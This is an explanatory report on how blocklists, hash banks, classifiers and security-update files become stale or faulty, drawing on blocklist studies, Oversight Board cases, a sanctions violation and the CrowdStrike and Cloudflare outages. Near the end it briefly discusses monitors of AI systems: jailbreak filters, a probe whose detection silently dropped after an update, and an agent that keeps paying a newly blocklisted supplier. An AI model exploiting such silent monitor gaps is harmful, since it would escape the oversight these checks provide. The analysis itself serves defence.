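*Unveiling Domain Blocklist Performance* (Affinito, Botta and Sperotto) tracked 13 lists of domain names from March 2020 to August 2024. In its preliminary results, some lists hardly changed, and some included domains whose registration had expired up to 4,000 days (about 11 years) earlier. Anyone can buy an expired name, so the next owner may find it already blocked.

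The same lists also lacked many of each other's entries. The study measured overlap between two lists as the number of shared entries divided by the size of the smaller list. This overlap was above 0.5 for only 16.7% of combinations, or about 13 of the 78 possible pairs. Some lists cover malware and others phishing, so low overlap is partly intentional. But in three examples, a domain on one list took 7 to 11 days to appear on another.

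### Addresses that change hands

Lists of network addresses become wrong much faster because internet providers move addresses between customers. RIPE Labs' *Reasons Dynamic Addresses Change* found that some providers do this on a schedule, most commonly every 24 hours or a multiple of that.

Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, searched 151 public blocklists for addresses that change hands or that several people share at once. To find the first kind, they used logs from small measuring devices that volunteers connect to their home networks. If a device had received at least eight addresses in 16 months and kept each for a day or less on average, they treated the surrounding block of 256 addresses as changing hands daily. To find shared addresses, they contacted users of BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and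 looked for two or more who answered from the same address.

| Type of address | Number on the lists | Average time listed | Removed within two days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 2.2 million | 9 days | 42% |
| Changes hands daily | 22,700 | 3 days | 77.5% |
| Shared by several users | 29,700 | 10 days | 60% |

Blocklists remove addresses that are reassigned to new users faster than other addresses, but still too slowly. If an address gets a new user every day and stays listed for three days, it blocks people who did nothing wrong for about two of those days. Some reused addresses stayed listed for all 44 days of the longer observation period, so the maximum listing time could be longer.

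An up-to-date entry can still block innocent people who share an address with an attacker. The researchers found at least 78 users behind one listed address, though in most cases they detected only two. Refreshing the list more often wouldn't help these users while the attacker is still active.

Both counts are minimums, because the measuring devices are mostly in Europe and North America and the other method detects only BitTorrent users. The researchers also surveyed 65 network operators, and 59% used blocklists to block traffic directly, so these errors reach ordinary users.

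Such lists also become incomplete as new addresses appear. In *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026), a frozen list of volunteers' computers that help people get around censorship covered about 80% of those active the next day and 65% of those active a week later.

### Has AI made blocklists useless?

None of these studies compares AI-made phishing sites with others, so they can't show whether AI has made listing slower. The evidence also doesn't support the stronger claim by some security vendors, who sell products that would replace blocklists, that AI-generated phishing has made the lists useless.

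The main weakness is also much older than generative AI. Most lists missed over 80% of new sites in 2009, and planted sites with a simple mouse check escaped every list in 2019. A blocklist compares addresses, so an entry blocks a page equally well no matter how convincing the text is or whether a person or a language model wrote it. More convincing text may still draw more victims before anyone reports the page.

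AI could do more damage by making it easier to use new addresses. Suppose 10,000 people receive a link to the same page, and the list blocks it after 2,000 have clicked. The entry can still protect the other 8,000. If the attacker sends each person a different address, a list of exact addresses protects nobody, because each address is added only after its one recipient has clicked. Phishing kits could already generate many addresses on one domain by 2020, and an operator can respond by blocking the whole domain. Blocking the domain works less well on a hacked website, because it also blocks the owner's legitimate pages.

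*PhishLumos* (2025) describes a group of AI agents that start from one phishing address and write rules to find the rest of the campaign. The system found 77,391 addresses that were not in the original data, and 80.5% of them were later flagged by at least one of 90 security products. A single flag is weak confirmation, since the malware studies required four flags. Still, if most of these addresses were malicious, AI can also help defenders discover phishing pages sooner.

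## Case reports of stale entries and faulty updates

Outsiders can test public blocklists, but they usually see a company's internal lists and training data only when something goes wrong and leaves an official record. These records give more detail about causes than outside measurements can, but they over-represent failures that victims complain about, such as disappearing posts and computer crashes, and omit harm that a monitor lets through unnoticed.

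### A cartoon in a bank of criminal images

Meta stores hashes, or digital fingerprints, of images in collections it calls Media Matching Service banks. When reviewers decide that an image breaks a rule, the system adds its hash to a bank. Depending on the bank, the system then deletes every copy it finds, covers it with a warning or leaves it alone. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also search old posts.

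In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest showing three officers beating a person on the ground. A reviewer later added the cartoon by mistake to a bank of images linked to criminal organisations. In January 2022, 16 months after the post, Facebook's software matched the cartoon to the bank and deleted it. The post had three views, and nobody had reported it.

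The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to hear appeals, makes binding rulings on individual posts and non-binding recommendations. Its *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that users then appealed against 215 deletions of the cartoon and that Meta's reviewers upheld 210 of those appeals, or 98%. Those decisions reversed individual deletions but left the cartoon in the bank, where it could cause more.

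Meta had an alert for this problem. The deletions and successful appeals triggered it, and an engineering team received it around the time the post was taken down. A month later, nobody had reviewed the entry, and Meta removed it only after the Board took up the case. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for checking the image.

The case reached the Board because of a second mistake, when a reviewer upheld the deletion under a different rule. This made the user's appeal one of the five that failed. Users who won their appeals had no reason to go further, so the Board would probably never have heard of the cartoon if Meta had decided all 215 appeals correctly.

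Meta's procedure for this bank already required two reviewers to agree before an image was added. Five wrong decisions in 215 appeals is an error rate of 2.3%. If reviewers made independent errors at that rate, two would both be wrong about once in 1,850 images, and three about once in 80,000. In practice, errors are correlated, because the same drawing can mislead several people. A large bank will therefore contain some wrong entries however many reviewers check each one, and it needs a quick way to remove them.

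### What Meta changed

The Board recommended that Meta recheck images with many successful appeals, limit the time between flagging a wrong entry and removing it, and publish error rates for each policy. Meta partly accepted the first two recommendations and rejected the third. It argues in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that figures for individual banks could confuse people, because a later step may correct an earlier error. In the cartoon case, however, the appeals corrected 210 decisions but not the entry that caused them. Meta also barred the Board from publishing the total number of deletions.

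Meta (2023) and later progress reports describe the changes since then:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | Some established banks pick out images with a high appeal rate within 48 hours |
| May 2023 | Some teams require three reviewers to agree before adding an image; staff periodically clear out wrong entries |
| Second half of 2024 | A new system pauses action on an image that matches many harmless posts; staff should review it within 36 hours |

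The 2024 change matters most because it alters what happens if nobody responds. In 2022, deletions continued until someone acted on the alert. Under the new system, which Meta calls spike detection, deletions stop until someone has reviewed the image. A harmful image can therefore circulate during the pause, which may last longer than 36 hours if reviewers miss their target.

In its 2022 reply, Meta also expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses an image after a small number of successful appeals if the success rate is high enough. Meta did not give either threshold. If the rule required five successful appeals and a success rate of at least half, the cartoon would almost certainly have triggered it by the sixth appeal. A rule based on successful appeals is also hard to abuse, because a group that floods Meta with appeals for a violent image still has to convince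 the reviewers.

Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a status table from June 2026, lists the recommendation on rechecking images as complete and the one on time limits as in progress. "Complete" can mean Meta has carried out only part of a recommendation. The Board had also asked for data on how quickly Meta removes wrong entries. Without such data, outsiders can't tell whether staff meet the 36-hour target.

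Meta's lists of hate symbols have a similar weakness. Some symbols, such as the Odal rune, have both neo-Nazi and harmless uses, and their meanings can change. In 2025, the Oversight Board found that Meta continuously updated one of its three symbol lists but had never completed a systematic audit of the other two. Meta removes any image of certain listed symbols if it is posted without a caption or context, so an obsolete entry can lead Meta to remove harmless posts. The Board asked for regular audits and for an alarm like the one Meta had built for image banks. In June 2026, Meta was still assessing whether either was feasible.

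### Racist emojis that Meta left up

Missing entries are harder to prove than wrong ones. In May 2025, two posts on Meta's platforms used monkey emojis to refer to Black people. One was a Brazilian video, viewed more than 22,000 times, about football clubs competing for young players. The other was a comment under an Instagram video that condemned racism in Ireland. Twelve people reported the video and 62 reported the comment, but Meta removed both posts only in July, after the Oversight Board selected the cases.

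The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) mostly points to causes other than stale data for Meta's failure to remove two posts, a video and a comment. Its recommendation that Meta audit its training data and regularly add new hateful uses of emojis does suggest that the data was stale. Meta's automated systems flagged both posts as possible violations. A classifier then judged the video harmless, and took no action on the comment because it could not confidently tell that the text was in English. The users' reports did not get priority for human review. A routing fault also sent the video to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese, and when users appealed, human reviewers left both posts up.

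Missing training examples could plausibly explain only the verdict on the video, and the Board does not show that they did. Meta's internal guidance already listed the monkey emoji as a possible racist comparison, and a study of abuse aimed at footballers in 2020 had found emojis in 29% of racist tweets. Meta also says that its classifiers prioritize removing explicit violations, to avoid wrongful removals. A classifier set up this way may miss an implied insult even if its training data is recent.

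Meta says in *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025, updated in April 2026 with Meta's reply) that it generally updates the classifier's training data every day and includes content from user reports. But human reviewers at first judged both posts acceptable. If the posts entered the training data with those labels, the updates trained the classifier to repeat the mistake.

Meta also says it continuously monitors the classifiers' precision, but precision can stay high while the classifiers miss most emoji abuse. The company is considering sharing with the Board what it learns about its training data, but only confidentially.

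Future training data will include posts that Meta's more advanced AI has acted on. The classifiers could learn new coded language from these posts faster than from human labelling, but they could also learn the larger model's mistakes.

### Claims banned for the length of an emergency

An entry can also become obsolete when the reason for it ends. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Meta removed posts that made any of about 80 listed claims, such as that the vaccines contained microchips. The policy covered only claims that were false and likely to contribute to imminent physical harm during a public health emergency. When the emergency ended, the grounds for removal no longer applied, even to claims that were still false.

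Meta asked the Oversight Board in 2022 whether it should keep removing these claims. The Board's April 2023 opinion, *Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation*, advised Meta to continue while the World Health Organization (WHO)'s global emergency lasted, but to reassess every claim on the list. The WHO ended the emergency two weeks later. In June, Meta stopped applying the rules except in countries that still had an emergency declaration.

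At least one entry had gone out of date earlier, for a different reason. Meta added the claim that the virus was man-made in February 2021 and dropped it that May, as investigations into the virus's origin continued. The emergency was still in force, but the evidence no longer justified treating the question as settled.

An operator could handle both situations by storing each entry with the grounds for it. When an emergency ends or a health authority changes its advice, a program can find every entry that depended on the emergency or the old advice. An expiry score based only on age would not reflect these events, because they can happen a week or three years after someone adds the entry.

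Meta also uses the word "complete" loosely in this case. The Board had asked for a separate report section on governments' requests to remove health misinformation. Meta marks this recommendation as complete in its report for the second half of 2025, but it refers readers to existing reports that do not identify every such request.

### An up-to-date list that the bank checked too rarely

The US Treasury publishes a sanctions list of people and organisations that American banks may not serve. A bank has to check new customers against the list and recheck existing customers when the Treasury adds entries. MidFirst Bank, in Oklahoma, did not recheck its existing customers quickly enough.

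According to the Treasury's 2022 finding of violation, MidFirst kept accounts open for two people for 14 days after the Treasury added them to its sanctions list, and processed 34 payments for them. The bank's screening vendor checked the whole customer base only once a month. Its daily check covered only new customers and those with certain account changes, but the bank believed it compared all customers with new entries. The Treasury did not fine the bank.

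With monthly checks, a new entry takes effect after about 15 days on average, so a 14-day delay was typical. Daily checks would reduce the average to half a day. The interval between checks has the same effect as the time between downloads in the coverage formula for blocklists. Adding names to the list faster would have made little difference, because most of the delay came from the monthly schedule.

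The same mistake could easily occur at the purchasing service. The service might check a supplier's address in January and save the result as "approved". If the address goes on the blocklist in March, the agent may keep paying the supplier because of the January approval. To measure this delay, the company could create a fictitious supplier, add its address to a test copy of the list and time how long the alarm takes. This test works like planting harmless phishing pages, and a bank could run it with a fictitious customer.

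### A signature update that crashed Windows

The remaining cases involve data that was fresh but faulty. CrowdStrike sells security software that looks for signs of attack on its customers' computers. The company regularly sends out small content updates that specify which behaviour the software should look for. In 2024, customers could delay new versions of the software, but content updates went to everyone at once.

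On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released an update meant to detect attacks that misuse a Windows communication feature, but the update crashed Windows. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the format for these updates defined 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Earlier updates accepted any value in the last field, so the program never had to read it. The July update required a specific value there, so the program tried to read a value that didn't exist.

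CrowdStrike had checked the update with a validation tool, but the tool also assumed that the program would supply 21 values. Earlier tests had missed the problem because they accepted anything in the last field. Running the update on an ordinary computer would have revealed the fault immediately.

The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update had crashed about 8.5 million computers by then. Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet downloaded it but did not repair those that had crashed. Many crashed again when restarted, and someone had to delete the faulty file by hand. After about ten days, 99% of the affected software was back online.

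### A bot-detection file that grew too large

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. Its scoring model reads a file that lists the features to use. The company rebuilds this file every five minutes and distributes it across its network, because bot operators change their methods quickly.

*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the company's post-mortem, explains how a change to database permissions damaged a file that listed features for the company's software. The change made a database query return duplicate rows, more than doubling the number of rows. The software normally used about 60 features and had a fixed limit of 200. When the file exceeded that limit, the software crashed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages.

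Cloudflare was changing the database gradually, so at first some of the files generated every five minutes were good and others were bad. Websites failed, recovered and failed again, which led the engineers to suspect an attack. The errors began at about 11:20 UTC. The engineers stopped producing new files at 14:24 and distributed an older one, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30.

An older version of Cloudflare's software handled the same file without crashing but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that used the scores to block bots also blocked people. If the fault had made every request look human instead, the company might have taken much longer to notice.

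### Checking an update before release

Both companies responded with stricter validation. CrowdStrike began to check that the number of fields matches the number of values, and added a check inside the program to keep it from reading a missing value. It also expanded its tests to cover specific values in every field. Cloudflare decided to check files from its own systems as strictly as files from customers, and to add more switches to turn off a faulty feature across the whole network.

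A simple rule that rejects any file whose number of entries has changed by more than 20% since the last version would have stopped Cloudflare's file. It would also delay a legitimate update after a large new attack, so someone has to be available to approve exceptions. The rule would not have stopped CrowdStrike's update, which was a normal size.

An operator needs labelled examples to test whether a monitor still detects harm, because size checks and crash tests don't measure detection. Sangfor, for example, uses labelled examples to test each new jailbreak filter on earlier threats.

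### Staged release and its cost

CrowdStrike also adopted staged release, in which an update goes to a small group of computers first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. If the July update had gone to only 1% of computers for the first two hours, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million, because the company withdrew it after 78 minutes.

The other 99% would have waited two hours for protection. For phishing sites that last 20 hours on average, increasing the listing delay from 10 to 12 hours lowers coverage from 61% to 55%. For sites that last an hour on average, two extra hours would remove 86% of the list's coverage.

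A simple rule can help decide how long to wait. Let p be the probability that an update is faulty, H the harm it would do if everyone received it, h the harm that a good update prevents per hour and s the length of the first stage in hours. If the first stage includes a share f of users, staging avoids an average harm of p × (1 − f) × H and costs about (1 − f) × h × s. The share cancels out, so staging is worthwhile if

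p × H > h × s.

Suppose one in 250 of the purchasing service's signature updates is faulty, and a faulty one would stop 5,000 orders. The expected harm is 20 stopped orders per update, which the company considers as bad as one fraudulent payment. During a wave of attacks, a new signature blocks one fraudulent payment an hour, so the first stage should last no more than an hour. For a routine signature that blocks one a day, the first stage can last up to 24 hours.

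The rule assumes that the first stage lasts long enough to reveal the fault. Although a crash shows up in minutes, a drop in detection may never show up. For example, the Mistral update that halved a probe's detection rate also reduced false alarms.

Urgent fixes create pressure to skip the stages of a gradual rollout. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was gradually releasing a firewall change to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in a popular web framework. Its engineers then turned off an internal testing tool through a system that sends changes to the whole network within seconds. According to *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025*, this second change exposed an old bug and caused errors for about 28% of the company's web traffic for roughly 25 minutes. The outage came 17 days after the November failure, before Cloudflare had finished its planned improvements.

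### Going back to an older version

Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, limits the damage from faults that get through. It requires a stored copy that is known to work and a monitor that can still load it; the crashed Windows computers often could not. The operator also has to stop the process that produces new versions. Otherwise, at Cloudflare, where a new file was generated every five minutes, the next one could have replaced the good file with another bad one.

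Restoring an older version also undoes every correction made since then. If Meta restored last month's copy of an image bank to fix a faulty update, an image that staff had removed last week would return to the bank and cause deletions again. To prevent this, an operator can keep a separate record of removed entries and reapply the removals after every rollback. New entries also need to be recorded and reapplied, or the monitor will miss threats that it could detect before the rollback.

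A program can also roll back automatically by rejecting any invalid file and keeping the last good one. This would have kept Cloudflare's network running in November. But if every later file is also invalid, the program will continue with increasingly old data and report no errors. The operator therefore needs an alarm based on the age of the data in use. For a file that should change every five minutes, the alarm could go off when the data is 15 minutes old.
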